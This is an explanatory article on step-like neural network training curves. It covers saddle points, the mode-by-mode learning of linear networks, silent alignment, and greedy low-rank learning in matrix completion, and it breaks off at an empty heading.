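# Step-like training of neural networks: the evidence that complexity rises between plateaus, and the explanation from singular learning theory

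## What is a step-like training curve, and what does model complexity mean here?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and training is the search for good values for them. The loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers on the training data, and it is zero for a perfect fit. Gradient descent, the standard training method, finds the direction in which the loss falls most steeply from the current weights, takes a small step that way, and repeats this thousands or millions of times. The training curve is a plot of the loss against the number of steps.

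In a step-like training curve, the loss hardly changes for a long time (a plateau), drops quickly, and then flattens again at a lower level. Many other training curves fall fast and then level off smoothly. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks* (Pesme and Flammarion, 2023) describes step-like curves as piecewise constant, with the network suddenly learning a new "feature" at each jump. Researchers call this pattern incremental learning, stage-like learning or saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

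In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) trained networks with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons to tell apart images of two handwritten digits, starting from random weights about a millionth in size. The loss stayed flat, dropped, stayed flat again and dropped again. The second plateau lasted longer for 3 against 5, which look alike, than for 0 against 1. They also tracked the singular values of the first weight matrix. The number of singular values well above zero is roughly the number of independent patterns in the input that the matrix responds to. One singular value grew during the first drop and another during the second, while a third stayed close to zero.

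The general claim is that, beyond this example, the network computes a definite function on each plateau, and that this function is more complex than the one it computed on the plateau before. This claim combines three things that don't always occur together: the curve has steps, the weights linger near special points during the plateaus, and complexity rises. In what theorists call the lazy regime, a network behaves almost like a model that is linear in its parameters. Zhang and colleagues point out that such a network still learns some components of the target before others, but its loss falls without plateaus. A sudden drop in the loss also doesn't require a sudden change in any part of the network. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which many attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in a text)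 develop gradually, and the sharp transition comes only from adding up their contributions.

It is unsettled how widely the claim holds. According to Zhang and colleagues, by the end of 2025 the full sequence of steps had been proved only for the diagonal linear network, a simplified model in which each input coordinate has its own weights, and the proof requires vanishingly small starting weights. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) lists the full course of training in deeper networks as an open problem. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) argues that the step-like pattern in its pure form best fits early training and simple settings, and that in large networks it becomes mixed with noisy, high-dimensional effects.

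### A saddle in two parameters

The smallest network with a plateau has one input, one hidden neuron and one output, and does nothing but multiply. It takes a number x, multiplies it by b and then by a, and returns abx. If the right answer is x itself, a natural loss is

f(a, b) = (1 − ab)²/2.

*Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Wendin and Altafini, 2025) works through this case with a general target σ in place of 1. The gradient of f has components −b(1 − ab) and −a(1 − ab). A critical point is a setting of the parameters where the gradient is zero. The critical points here are the points on the curve ab = 1, where the loss is zero, and the origin, a = b = 0, where the loss is 1/2. The points on the curve are minima, meaning that no small move from them lowers the loss.

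Moving a short distance from the origin along a = b = t lowers the loss to (1 − t²)²/2, while moving along a = t and b = −t raises it to (1 + t²)²/2. A critical point where the loss falls in some directions and rises in others is called a saddle.

To see what a saddle does to training, it helps to let the steps of gradient descent become infinitely small. The result is gradient flow, a differential equation in which the weights slide continuously downhill:

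da/dt = b(1 − ab), db/dt = a(1 − ab).

Along any such path the loss f changes at the rate df/dt = −2(a² + b²)f, so the speed of learning depends on the size of the weights as well as on the remaining error. At a = b = 0.001, the network outputs almost zero for every input. The loss is almost exactly 1/2 and falls at a rate of about 0.000002, so this start is on a plateau. At a = 2, b = 0, the network outputs zero for every input and the loss is also 1/2, but it falls about two million times faster, so this start is not on a plateau.

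On the path from a = b = 0.001, the loss curve has a clear step. The loss is still above 0.4 after 5.8 units of time, then falls to 0.005 by 8.0. If the starting weights are a thousand times smaller, those times become 12.7 and 14.9, so the plateau lasts about twice as long but the drop still takes 2.2 units. Plateaus are longer when the weights start smaller because the weights have to grow by many factors of ten before the output changes noticeably.

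The saddle delays training here but does not trap it. Wendin and Altafini show that only paths starting exactly on the line a = −b run into the origin. A random start almost surely misses that line. Deeper networks take even longer to leave the saddle. With three weights in a row, the loss becomes (1 − abc)²/2 and all its second derivatives vanish at the origin, so the surface there is flatter and a downhill direction is harder to detect. A saddle is called strict if the second derivatives are enough to identify a downhill direction, and non-strict if they are not.

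### Small and large starting weights

The scale of the starting weights therefore strongly affects training. With a small initialization, the random starting weights are close to zero, so the network begins near the saddle at the origin. A large initialization starts it farther away, often near a minimum.

Wendin and Altafini simulated training from near the origin and from far away, using a linear network with five layers of weights, 198 weights in total, and four singular values to learn. (A linear network only multiplies by matrices, so what it computes is itself a matrix.) When it started near the origin, the network typically learned the singular values one at a time, from largest to smallest, with a plateau before each. When it started far away, it learned all four together, orders of magnitude faster, and showed no steps. In wide networks, starting far away often leads to the lazy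 regime. There is no sharp border between training with steps and training without them. When Zhang and colleagues increased the initial scale, the plateaus gradually shortened. At intermediate scales the steps were faint, but the network still moved roughly from simpler to more complex solutions.

### Singular values and rank

One pair of weights produces only one drop in the loss. A small matrix shows where more drops come from. The matrix M with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) sends the vector (1, 1) to (3, 3), stretching it by 3, and sends (1, −1) to itself, stretching it by 1. These stretch factors are the singular values of M. In general, a matrix also turns the vectors it stretches, so each singular value has an input direction and an output direction. A singular value and its two directions together make up one mode.

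The rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values. M has rank 2. Deleting its smaller mode leaves the matrix with rows (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 1.5), which has rank 1. This matrix maps (1, 1) to the same vector as M does, but maps (1, −1) to zero. No rank-one matrix is closer to M. In trained networks singular values are rarely exactly zero, so experimenters usually use effective rank, which ignores the very small ones. A matrix with singular values 3 and 0.001 has rank 2 but effective rank 1.

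Now let a two-layer linear network learn M. If the inputs are uncorrelated and equally spread, and the weights line up with the directions of M, the loss splits into two copies of the earlier example:

(3 − a₁b₁)²/2 + (1 − a₂b₂)²/2.

At the origin the network computes the zero matrix, which has rank 0, and the loss is 5. Suppose the first pair of weights grows until a₁b₁ = 3 while the second pair is still near zero. The network then computes the rank-one matrix above, and the loss is 0.5. If the second pair were exactly zero, this would be a critical point, specifically a saddle, because growing the second pair lowers the loss. A run that passes nearby slows down, so the curve shows a second plateau. Once the second pair has also grown, the network computes M, which has rank 2, and the loss is zero.

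*Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2025) sketches the same course for networks in general. Training stays near the origin until it finds an escape direction. If the solution it then reaches is too sparse to fit the data, it approaches another saddle at a lower loss.

### Other measures of complexity

Rank is a natural measure of complexity for networks that compute matrices, but most networks do not. Zhang and colleagues instead count effective units, the smallest number of hidden neurons, convolutional kernels (small filters that slide across an image) or attention heads that the same architecture would need to compute the same function. For a fully connected linear network, this number equals the rank. For a network of ReLU neurons, which output zero when their input is negative, more effective units mean more kinks in the function.

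In *SGD learning on neural networks* (2023), Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz measure the complexity of the target by how many new input variables the network must combine at once to learn the next part of it. In one of their runs, the network first fitted a term in two variables, then stayed on a plateau until it had found three more. Another measure, the local learning coefficient (LLC), comes from singular learning theory, a Bayesian theory of models in which different parameters can give the same predictions. The LLC measures how quickly the volume of nearby low-loss parameters shrinks as the loss tolerance decreases.

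These measures need not agree, if only because they describe different things: a matrix, a function within an architecture, a target, and a neighbourhood in parameter space. They disagree, for example, in networks of tanh neurons, whose response flattens out for large inputs. When these networks start from small weights, their first-layer matrix becomes rank one, as Zhang and colleagues found, because tanh is nearly linear around zero. But tanh neurons whose input weights point in the same direction and differ in size do not generally add up to a single tanh neuron, so the number of effective units is larger than the rank.

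Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, report a similar mismatch between two other notions of complexity. Networks tend to learn simple statistics of the data before complicated ones, and slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones, but neither tendency is a straightforward generalization of the other.

Because complexity can be measured in many ways, researchers could choose a measure afterwards to fit the curve. Chen and colleagues, in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023), observed that work on deep linear networks had generally defined complexity ad hoc, in ways that depend on the data distribution. Some definitions also make part of the claim nearly automatic. If a plateau sits at the best function that two units can compute, then any later plateau with a lower loss must need at least three. We would still need to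 explain why a network with a thousand units pauses near a two-unit solution. The definition of the LLC, by contrast, does not force it to rise when the loss falls.

### Origins

Researchers studied these saddles before step-like training curves drew much interest. Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, described every critical point of a linear network with one hidden layer, under mild conditions on the data. Apart from weight changes that leave the computed map the same, there is a single minimum, and every other critical point is a saddle where the network has learned the wrong modes or too few of them. Their formula for the loss at a critical point subtracts one eigenvalue for each mode present. For the matrix M above, this gives the levels 5, 0.5 and 0, but also a saddle at 4.5 where only the smaller mode is present, so knowing the saddles is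 not enough to predict which of them a run will visit. In a companion paper, *Linear Learning*, Baldi added that saddles with lower loss are harder to escape because fewer directions lead out, and asked whether the spacing of the saddles met early in a descent could help to set the learning rate. Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, proved that every local minimum of a linear network is global, whatever the network's depth. For non-linear networks, the starting point is *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons* (2000), in which Fukumizu and Amari showed that a critical point of a small network becomes whole lines of critical points in a network with one more hidden neuron. They started a three-neuron network next to such a line, and the error barely moved for about 50,000 passes through the data before it fell steeply. Fukumizu,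 Yamaguchi and colleagues (2019), in *Semi-flat minima and saddle points by embedding neural networks to overparameterization*, compared three ways of placing a small network inside a wider one and found that the surrounding loss landscape differs between smooth and ReLU neurons. The 2025 work of Zhang and colleagues extends the construction to convolutional networks and attention.

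## Why does a linear network learn its target one piece at a time?

Baldi and Hornik's description of the saddles does not determine which ones a training run will pass or how long it will stay near each. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013, *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*) worked out both for a linear network with two layers of weights, under three assumptions. The inputs are whitened, meaning that their coordinates are uncorrelated and each have variance one. The starting weights are aligned with the target, so that each mode has its own hidden direction. They are also balanced, so that each mode has equal strength in both layers. The matrix equations of training then split into separate equations with one unknown each, which can be solved by hand.

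### One equation for each mode

The network computes W₂W₁x. Let C be the matrix of average products between the correct outputs and the inputs. With whitened inputs, C is also the best linear map from inputs to outputs, so it is the target. Apart from a constant that no linear map can remove, the loss is half the sum of the squared entries of C − W₂W₁. Gradient flow on this loss gives

dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(C − W₂W₁), dW₂/dt = (C − W₂W₁)W₁ᵀ,

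where ᵀ exchanges the rows and columns of a matrix. In general the modes interfere with one another here, because several of them use the same hidden neurons. An aligned start removes the interference. Write the target as a sum of modes sᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ, where vᵢ is the input direction and uᵢ the output direction, and give each mode its own hidden direction rᵢ, perpendicular to all the others:

W₁ = Σ bᵢrᵢvᵢᵀ, W₂ = Σ aᵢuᵢrᵢᵀ.

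The first layer turns vᵢ into bᵢrᵢ, and the second turns rᵢ into aᵢuᵢ, so the network's strength along the mode is the product wᵢ = aᵢbᵢ. When these sums go into the gradient-flow equations, every term that mixes two modes vanishes, since the directions are perpendicular. Both matrices also keep this form throughout training. What remains for each mode is

da/dt = b(s − ab), db/dt = a(s − ab),

the two-parameter example from before with s in place of 1. The difference a² − b² never changes, because a² and b² grow at the same rate. A balanced start has a = b, so the two stay equal. The product w = ab changes at the rate (a² + b²)(s − w), and since a² and b² now both equal w,

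dw/dt = 2w(s − w).

This is the logistic equation, also used for populations that grow towards a limit. From a starting value w₀ its solution is

w(t) = s / (1 + (s/w₀ − 1)e^(−2st)).

### A long wait and a short rise

As long as w is far below s, the factor s − w is almost constant and w grows exponentially at the rate 2s. The mode reaches half its final strength at

t = ln(s/w₀ − 1)/(2s), or roughly ln(1/w₀)/(2s) when w₀ is tiny.

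A mode's rise from 10% to 90% takes (ln 9)/s, or about 2.2/s, whatever its starting value. With s = 1, this gives the 2.2 units of the earlier example. The half-rise time also has s in the denominator, so a mode twice as strong starts to rise in about half the time and rises twice as fast. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli quote a time of ln(s/ε)/s for a mode to go from ε to within ε of its final value. This is twice the half-rise time because the logistic curve is symmetric, so the second half of the rise takes as long as the first.

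A linear model with a single layer of weights can represent the same maps, but each of its modes obeys dw/dt = s − w. Starting from zero, every mode, strong or weak, reaches half its final strength at t = ln 2, about 0.69, and the loss falls smoothly, without steps. The sequence therefore comes from the factor w on the right-hand side of the two-layer equation, not from the data alone. That factor appears because each layer's gradient is proportional to the other layer's weight.

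### A target with three modes

Suppose the target has singular values 4, 2 and 1, and each mode starts at w₀ = 10⁻⁶, which means weights of 0.001 in both layers. The half-rise times are 1.90, 3.63 and 6.91. (The rough formula gives 1.73, 3.45 and 6.91.) The solution gives these values along the way:

| Time | Mode with s = 4 | Mode with s = 2 | Mode with s = 1 | Loss | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
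| 1 | 0.003 | 0.00005 | 0.00001 | 10.49 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 3.97 | 0.02 | 0.0001 | 2.46 | 1 |
| 5 | 4.00 | 1.99 | 0.02 | 0.48 | 2 |
| 10 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 3 |

The loss is half the sum of the squared errors, so it starts at (16 + 4 + 1)/2 = 10.5. Learning the first mode removes the 16 and lowers the loss to 2.5. Learning the second lowers it to 0.5, and learning the third lowers it to 0. The three plateaus last about 1.9, 1.7 and 3.3 units of time, measured between the half-rise times.

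The network learns the strongest mode first here partly because all three modes start at the same size. If the mode with s = 1 had started at 0.01, it would have reached half strength at 2.30, ahead of the mode with s = 2. Small random weights also give the modes unequal starting sizes, but the time a mode takes to reach half strength depends only logarithmically on its starting size, so a factor of two or three rarely changes the order when the singular values are far apart.

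### Why the run slows down near truncated versions of the target

On the plateau at 2.5, the network computes the target's strongest mode and almost nothing else. Keeping only the k strongest modes of a matrix is called truncated singular value decomposition, and it gives the rank-k matrix closest to the original. At each plateau in the example, the network's matrix is close to one of these truncations of the target.

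Such a point is critical because both layers' gradients are zero there. Suppose the first k modes are fully learned and the others are exactly zero. The remaining error C − W₂W₁ contains only the unlearned modes. The second layer's outputs lie only in the output directions of the learned modes, which are perpendicular to those of the error, so the first-layer gradient, which is proportional to W₂ᵀ(C − W₂W₁), is zero. The same argument on the input side shows that the second-layer gradient is zero. Small weights for the next mode, in an unused hidden direction, change the loss just as they did near the origin of the two-parameter example, so the point is a strict saddle.

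The network can learn another piece only if its hidden layer has an unused direction. With only two hidden neurons, the network in the example would stop at a loss of 0.5, and the rank-two truncation would be its minimum. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli note that when a hidden layer is too narrow for all the modes, the only stable outcome is still the truncation to the strongest modes.

Three modes give eight combinations of learned and unlearned modes, and every combination except the full target is a saddle. The run in the table passes the origin and two of the other six saddles, and the waiting times explain why it passes those two.

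### Equal singular values merge the steps

If the singular values were 4, 2 and 2, the last two modes would rise together at time 3.63. The loss would go from 12 to 4 to 0, and the rank from 0 to 1 to 3, with no plateau at rank 2.

Nearly equal singular values have the same effect in practice. Modes with s = 2 and s = 1.9 reach half strength at times 3.63 and 3.80, but each takes about 1.1 units of time to rise, so the curve shows a single drop. The time between them grows very slowly as the starting weights shrink, and w₀ would have to be about 10⁻³⁶ for it to reach 1.1 units. The picture of rank rising by one at each step therefore assumes clear gaps between the singular values as well as small starting weights.

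### Learning broad categories before narrow ones

The same three researchers, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, later used these equations to model how children acquire concepts. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018), they trained a two-layer linear network to predict an item's properties from its identity. The four items in their smallest example are a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose.

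Suppose the four items, a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, have seven properties between them. All four grow, the two animals move, the two plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own (flying, swimming, bark or petals). The table of items and properties has singular values √7, √3, 1 and 1. The strongest mode describes what all four items share, the next separates animals from plants, and the last two separate canary from salmon and oak from rose. The network learns the modes in that order, but it learns the last two together because their singular values are equal, so its rank goes 0, 1, 2, 4.

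During the plateaus, the network also makes errors that nothing in the data supports. At rank one it predicts "can fly" with strength 0.25 for every item. At rank two the prediction for the salmon rises to 0.5, because the network still treats the salmon and the canary alike. The prediction drops to zero only when the network learns the third mode. Saxe and colleagues computed a curve of this shape for the prediction that a salmon can fly, and compared it with false beliefs that children pass through, such as that worms have bones. They also proved that a network with one layer of weights never shows this rise and fall.

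Saxe and colleagues also generated data by passing properties down an evolutionary tree, with a small chance of mutation on each branch. Broader distinctions in such data have larger singular values, so the network separates animals from plants before birds from fish. An earlier simulation of a non-linear network had shown the same progression, but without an explanation. The size of the singular values determines the order, rather than breadth itself. When the researchers made the middle-level categories very unlike one another, those categories had the larger singular values and gained the advantage in learning. The model agrees qualitatively with child development in the order and shape of the changes, but it does not predict the ages at which they happen.

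### Silent alignment

Real training starts from random weights, which are not aligned with the modes, but Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli found in 2013 that the logistic formula still worked reasonably well when those weights were small. They used 32 input patterns, each with 1,000 properties generated from a tree, and followed seven of the modes. A linear network stayed close to the predicted curves, though competition between modes delayed it somewhat. A network of tanh neurons also stayed close, but the researchers warned that this probably depends on the task.

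The reason lies in the first plateau. While the weights are tiny, the product W₂W₁ is negligible next to C. For each mode, let b be the vector of weights leading into the hidden layer and a the vector leading out of it. They then obey

da/dt = sb, db/dt = sa.

The sum a + b grows like e^(st) and the difference a − b shrinks like e^(−st). After a few multiples of 1/s the two vectors are nearly equal, so training itself has aligned and balanced the layers. Meanwhile the stronger modes outgrow the weaker ones. At time 1 in the table above, the first mode is already 55 times as strong as the second, although the loss has fallen by only about 0.1%.

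Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, named this silent alignment. It takes a time of order 1/s, however small the weights are, while the wait before the loss drops grows with the logarithm of 1/w₀. With small enough initial weights, alignment therefore finishes well before the loss drops. With several modes, the slowest has to align before the fastest is learned, and their condition for this is that 1/s_min be much smaller than ln(s_max/w₀)/s_max. In the example, these are 1 and 3.8, so the separation is only rough. They also trained a ReLU network on 1,000 whitened images of handwritten zeros and ones. A measure of alignment between the network's gradients and the labels levelled off at around time 50, while the loss began to change at around 300.

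Atanasov and colleagues said their derivation favoured transparency over rigour. Martin, Bach and Biroli's *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (October 2026) proved the effect for a random start. One layer begins at zero, and the other is a random matrix with perpendicular columns, scaled by a number ρ. As ρ goes to zero, the loss at any fixed time stays at its initial value, but the network's k leading directions still approach those of the target, with a squared error that shrinks at least as fast as e^(−2(s_k − s_{k+1})t). The gap between neighbouring singular values therefore controls how fast the directions align as well as how far apart the steps are.

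The loss falls only on a longer timescale. At time c·ln(1/ρ), the network has fully learned every singular value above 1/(2c) and none below, provided it has enough hidden neurons. A mode of strength s therefore appears at ln(1/ρ)/(2s), the same waiting time as from an aligned start. Between these times, the network computes a truncated singular value decomposition of the target, and Martin and colleagues checked that each of these points is a strict saddle. This stepwise learning was already known for two-layer linear networks. The paper's main new results concern very large networks, where the number of modes grows in proportion to the number of inputs. The singular values then lie so close together that the steps merge, and the network learns them continuously from largest to smallest while the loss falls smoothly. Saddle-to-saddle learning in a small network and smooth learning in a large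 one can therefore have the same mechanism.

In *The Accuracy Well*, Gusev, Golikov and Yarotsky (2026) tracked accuracy, meaning how often a network's largest output was the correct class. In many networks with small starting weights, accuracy rose early, fell while the loss had hardly moved, and recovered much later. At first all modes contribute to the tiny output, and together they can rank the classes well. Then the strongest mode dominates the output, and the network loses the distinctions that depended on weaker modes until it learns those modes properly.

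One task studied by Gusev and colleagues shows why equal singular values matter. The network has to learn a random assignment of inputs to outputs, and an output shared by m inputs gives a singular value proportional to √m. The network therefore favors the most common outputs at first, at the expense of all the others. If each input has a different output, all the singular values are equal and the whole target grows together. Gusev and colleagues found that a two-layer linear network keeps its early accuracy in that case. For another simple task, they proved that accuracy approaches 100%, collapses to 0 and returns to 100%. During the first plateau, the output is becoming simpler if we compare its modes with each other, but its effective rank is zero throughout if we compare them with the target, which is the comparison that matters for the loss.

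### Other starting weights and other inputs

Exact solutions now cover much more than the aligned, balanced case. The effect of imbalance is visible in a single mode. If λ = a² − b² is not zero, it stays constant and the mode equation becomes

dw/dt = √(λ² + 4w²)(s − w).

With λ = 0 this is the logistic equation. When |λ| is much larger than s, the square root is almost constant, and the equation is nearly that of a one-layer model sped up by a factor of |λ|. All modes then start moving immediately and together, which is why the earlier run that started at a = 2, b = 0 had no plateau.

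Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, solved the full matrix version, in which W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ equals λ times the identity matrix. Standard random initialization nearly satisfies this condition on the weights in very wide networks. Their solution requires whitened inputs and a hidden layer as wide as the smaller of the input and output layers, but not alignment with the target. It covers the continuous range from step-like learning to the lazy regime. Fukumizu had found an exact solution for λ = 0 in 1998. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) adds explicit solutions for ordinary Gaussian starting weights, without requiring balance or alignment.

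Gidel, Bach and Lacoste-Julien (2019), in *Implicit Regularization of Discrete Gradient Dynamics in Linear Neural Networks*, proved that gradient descent with finite steps gives the same sequence of truncated solutions, provided the steps are small enough. If we measure time in units of the logarithm of the inverse starting size, each mode's curve approaches a sudden jump as the starting size shrinks to zero.

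The assumption that the inputs are whitened has been harder to remove. The easy case is when the inputs vary along the same directions that the target uses, but by different amounts. If v is the variance of the inputs along a mode, the mode equation becomes dw/dt = 2w(s − vw). The mode rises to s/v, but the time before it rises still depends on s. A mode along which the inputs hardly vary can therefore end up large but be learned late. Gidel and colleagues allowed the directions to differ slightly, but their proof of sharp steps requires the mismatch to shrink far faster than the starting weights, so it does not go far beyond the easy case.

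When the directions do differ, the weights first align with the wrong ones. Atanasov and colleagues showed that with a single output, the first layer initially turns towards the target direction as distorted by the input correlations, then has to turn back while the loss is falling. When ReLU networks were trained on photographs with less whitening, alignment kept changing during the drop, and the loss fell on many timescales instead of along one S-shaped curve. Closed-form solutions are generally unavailable in this setting, according to *The Impact of Anisotropic Covariance Structure on the Training Dynamics* (2026). Martin and colleagues expect early alignment to survive, since the input correlations drop out of the equations while the weights are tiny. But they point out that without whitening, the order of learning may depend on the path that training takes, and the singular values of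 the target no longer determine it in advance.

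## Does rank still rise in steps when the data leave the answer open?

In the linear networks considered so far, the training data determined the target map completely, and the only open question was the order of learning. In matrix completion, the data are some of the entries of an unknown matrix, and the network has to fill in the rest. For example, if the matrix has rows (1, 2) and (2, ?), any number in the gap fits the data perfectly. A 4 makes the second row twice the first, so the matrix has rank one, while any other number gives rank two.

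In matrix sensing, each observation is a weighted sum of the entries of an unknown matrix, with known weights. Matrix completion is the special case in which each observation is a single entry. In both problems, a linear network multiplies its layers together to produce a matrix W, and the loss is the sum of squared errors on the observations. The hidden layers are wide enough for W to have full rank, so the architecture does not limit its rank. Yet gradient descent from small weights tends to return a matrix of low rank. That would make sense if training passed through rank one, rank two and so on, and stopped at the first rank that fits the data.

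### The nuclear norm conjecture

An older explanation, which does not involve steps in rank, is that gradient descent minimizes the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. Minimizing this norm among all matrices that fit the observations is a standard method of matrix completion, because the problem is convex and, with enough observations, the method recovers a low-rank matrix exactly. In 2017 Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured that gradient descent on a two-layer linear network finds this same matrix if the step size and starting weights are small enough. They proved it for measurement matrices that commute, meaning that the product of any two is the same in either order.

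Low rank and low nuclear norm often go together, but not always. In the example above, filling the gap with 4 gives a matrix of rank 1 whose only nonzero singular value is 5, so its nuclear norm is 5. Filling it with 1 gives rank 2 but a lower nuclear norm of 4, the sum of the singular values 3 and 1. The example does not test the conjecture, though, because the conjecture's exact form covers only symmetric matrices without negative eigenvalues. This excludes the matrix with the 1, and among the rest, the matrix with the 4 has both the lowest rank and the lowest nuclear norm.

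Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, extended the proof for commuting measurements to networks of any depth. If minimizing the nuclear norm fully explained which matrix a network finds, depth should not change the result. They tested this by completing random 100 × 100 matrices of rank 5 and rank 10 with networks of two, three and four layers, starting from weights of about 0.001. When the networks were given many entries, they all recovered the matrix, as did nuclear norm minimization. With fewer entries, networks with three and four layers had much smaller errors than those with two, and networks of every depth found matrices with a lower effective rank and a higher nuclear norm than the minimum-nuclear-norm solution. Smaller starting weights strengthened this tendency at depth two and had no visible effect at depths three and four.

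These measurements describe the matrix at the end of training, so they are evidence for a preference for low rank but not for plateaus.

### How depth separates the singular values

To explain the preference, Arora and colleagues worked out how fast each singular value grows. Suppose that all N layers contribute the same strength w to a mode, so that its singular value is σ = w^N. The gradient for one layer is proportional to the product of the other layers, w^(N−1). A change in that layer then changes σ by a further factor of w^(N−1), and all N layers change at once. Together this gives

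dσ/dt = N · σ^(2 − 2/N) · g,

where g is the rate at which the loss would fall if this mode alone grew stronger. Arora and colleagues proved the formula for any balanced start and a wide class of losses, including those of completion and sensing. For two layers and a fully observed target, g is s − σ, and the formula becomes the mode equation of the previous section.

If g is the same for both, a singular value of 0.01 grows 0.01 times as fast as a singular value of 1 at depth two, where the exponent is 1. At depth three the exponent is 4/3, and the smaller value grows about 0.002 times as fast.

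Small differences in g therefore produce large differences in size. Arora and colleagues solved the case of a single measurement, assuming that the singular vectors have stopped turning. The last column of the table applies their solution to two singular values that both start at 0.001, one with half the g of the other.

| Depth | Speed of a value of 0.01 relative to a value of 1 | Weaker value when the stronger one reaches 1 |
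|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.032 |
| 3 | 0.0022 | 0.0060 |
| 4 | 0.0010 | 0.0038 |

At depth three the weaker value cannot exceed 0.008, however large the stronger one becomes. Each further layer has a smaller effect than the last, because the exponent only rises from 4/3 towards 2.

The formula alone does not guarantee steps, because in matrix completion g depends on which entries are visible and on what the network has already learned, and the singular vectors turn during training. Arora and colleagues plotted singular values over time for a rank-5 matrix with 2,000 visible entries and for 10,000 film ratings from the MovieLens collection. Each value grew slowly near zero and then rose quickly, more abruptly at depth three than at depth two. But they were studying the solution that training reaches, and their theory does not show that a run comes near a saddle or predict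 how long a plateau lasts.

Depth also affects how small the starting weights must be for modes to be learned in separate steps. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (Gissin, Shalev-Shwartz and Daniely, 2019) studies a simplified model in which the data determine every mode and each singular value is a single weight raised to the power N, where N is the depth. It counts two modes as learned separately if the stronger one nearly reaches its target, say 80% of it, before the weaker one passes a small fraction of its own, say 20%. As the two targets get closer, the largest starting value that still separates the modes shrinks exponentially at depth two but only polynomially at depth three or more.

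By Gissin and colleagues' equations, a two-layer network learns target singular values of 1.1 and 1 in separate steps only if its own singular values start at about 10⁻¹³ or less, which means weights of about 0.0000003. In a three-layer network they can start at a few ten-thousandths, which means weights of about 0.07. A three-layer network can therefore show clear steps from starting weights of a practical size, where a two-layer network would learn both modes in one drop. Gissin and colleagues proved this only for targets that the data fully determine. They also trained a four-layer network on too few measurements to determine the answer, and the larger singular values still rose before the smaller ones.

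### Greedy Low-Rank Learning

Gidel and colleagues had described the path of a fully observed two-layer network as a series of best fits under a rank limit that loosens by one at a time. Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, turned this idea into an algorithm for problems where the data leave the answer open. They write the matrix as W = UUᵀ, which makes it symmetric without negative eigenvalues, and let f(W) be any smooth convex loss. Their algorithm, Greedy Low-Rank Learning, goes as follows:

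1. Start with W = 0 and no columns in U.
2. Compute −∇f(W), the change to W that would lower the loss fastest, and find its largest eigenvalue. If that eigenvalue is not positive, W is already optimal, and the algorithm stops.
3. Otherwise, add a tiny new column to U, pointing along the corresponding eigenvector. This raises the rank limit by one.
4. Run gradient descent on all the columns together until it reaches a critical point, then return to step 2.

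As a small example, suppose the data matrix has rows (4, 2, 0), (2, ?, 0) and (0, 0, 1), where ? marks the missing entry, and f is half the sum of the squared errors on the visible entries. At W = 0 the loss is 12.5, and −∇f is the data matrix with a zero in place of the missing entry. Its largest eigenvalue is 4.83, with eigenvector (0.92, 0.38, 0). The new column grows in that direction and gradually turns until it reaches (2, 1, 0). W then has rank one, with a 1 in place of the missing entry, and the loss is 0.5. The only remaining error is in the bottom right corner, so the next column points along (0, 0, 1) and grows until the loss is zero. The algorithm stops at rank two, although infinitely many matrices of rank three also fit the visible entries.

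The column has to change direction because the missing entry distorts its initial direction. Rank-1 Matrix Pursuit, an earlier greedy method, also adds one direction at a time, but then adjusts only that direction's coefficient. Greedy Low-Rank Learning continues to adjust the earlier columns themselves in every phase, just as training continues to adjust all the weights of a network.

Gradient flow has all the columns of U from the start, but it still follows nearly the same path. As in silent alignment, the strongest direction outgrows the others while U is still tiny. In the example, the growth rates (the eigenvalues of −∇f at W = 0) are 4.83 for the leading direction and 1 for the corner entry, so U is almost exactly rank one by the time the loss starts to fall. If W starts with 10⁻⁶ in each diagonal position and zeros elsewhere, the loss drops at about time 1.6, plateaus at 0.5, and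 drops again at about time 6.9.

Li, Luo and Lyu proved this in general for the first phase. They assume that the largest eigenvalue of −∇f(0) is positive and strictly larger than the next one, and that the starting matrix keeps some overlap with the corresponding eigenvector as that matrix shrinks towards zero. Gradient flow then converges to the first phase of the algorithm, after a shift in time that allows for the longer wait at the origin. If the rank-one matrix at the end of that phase is optimal, gradient flow also ends there, provided the loss is analytic (locally equal to a power series) and the path stays bounded. If it is not optimal, it is a strict saddle, and gradient flow from a random start has zero probability of ending at one.

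Li and colleagues' theorem about the later phases has a stronger condition. It applies if the run arrives near the critical point of rank r with some overlap with the next escape direction, and if that point is a local minimum among matrices of rank at most r. Gradient flow then leaves the point just as the algorithm does. They expected the condition to hold in all but exceptional cases, but did not prove that a run starting near zero meets it.

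Their experiments support that expectation. They completed a 20 × 20 matrix of rank 3 from 30% of its entries, using 20 random starts for each starting scale. As the starting weights shrank, gradient descent followed the algorithm's path more closely and passed near the same four critical points, from the zero matrix to the full answer. In their account, gradient flow also stays longer near each point when it starts from smaller weights. These results come much closer to demonstrating plateaus than the low final rank that Arora and colleagues measured.

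### A counterexample to the conjecture

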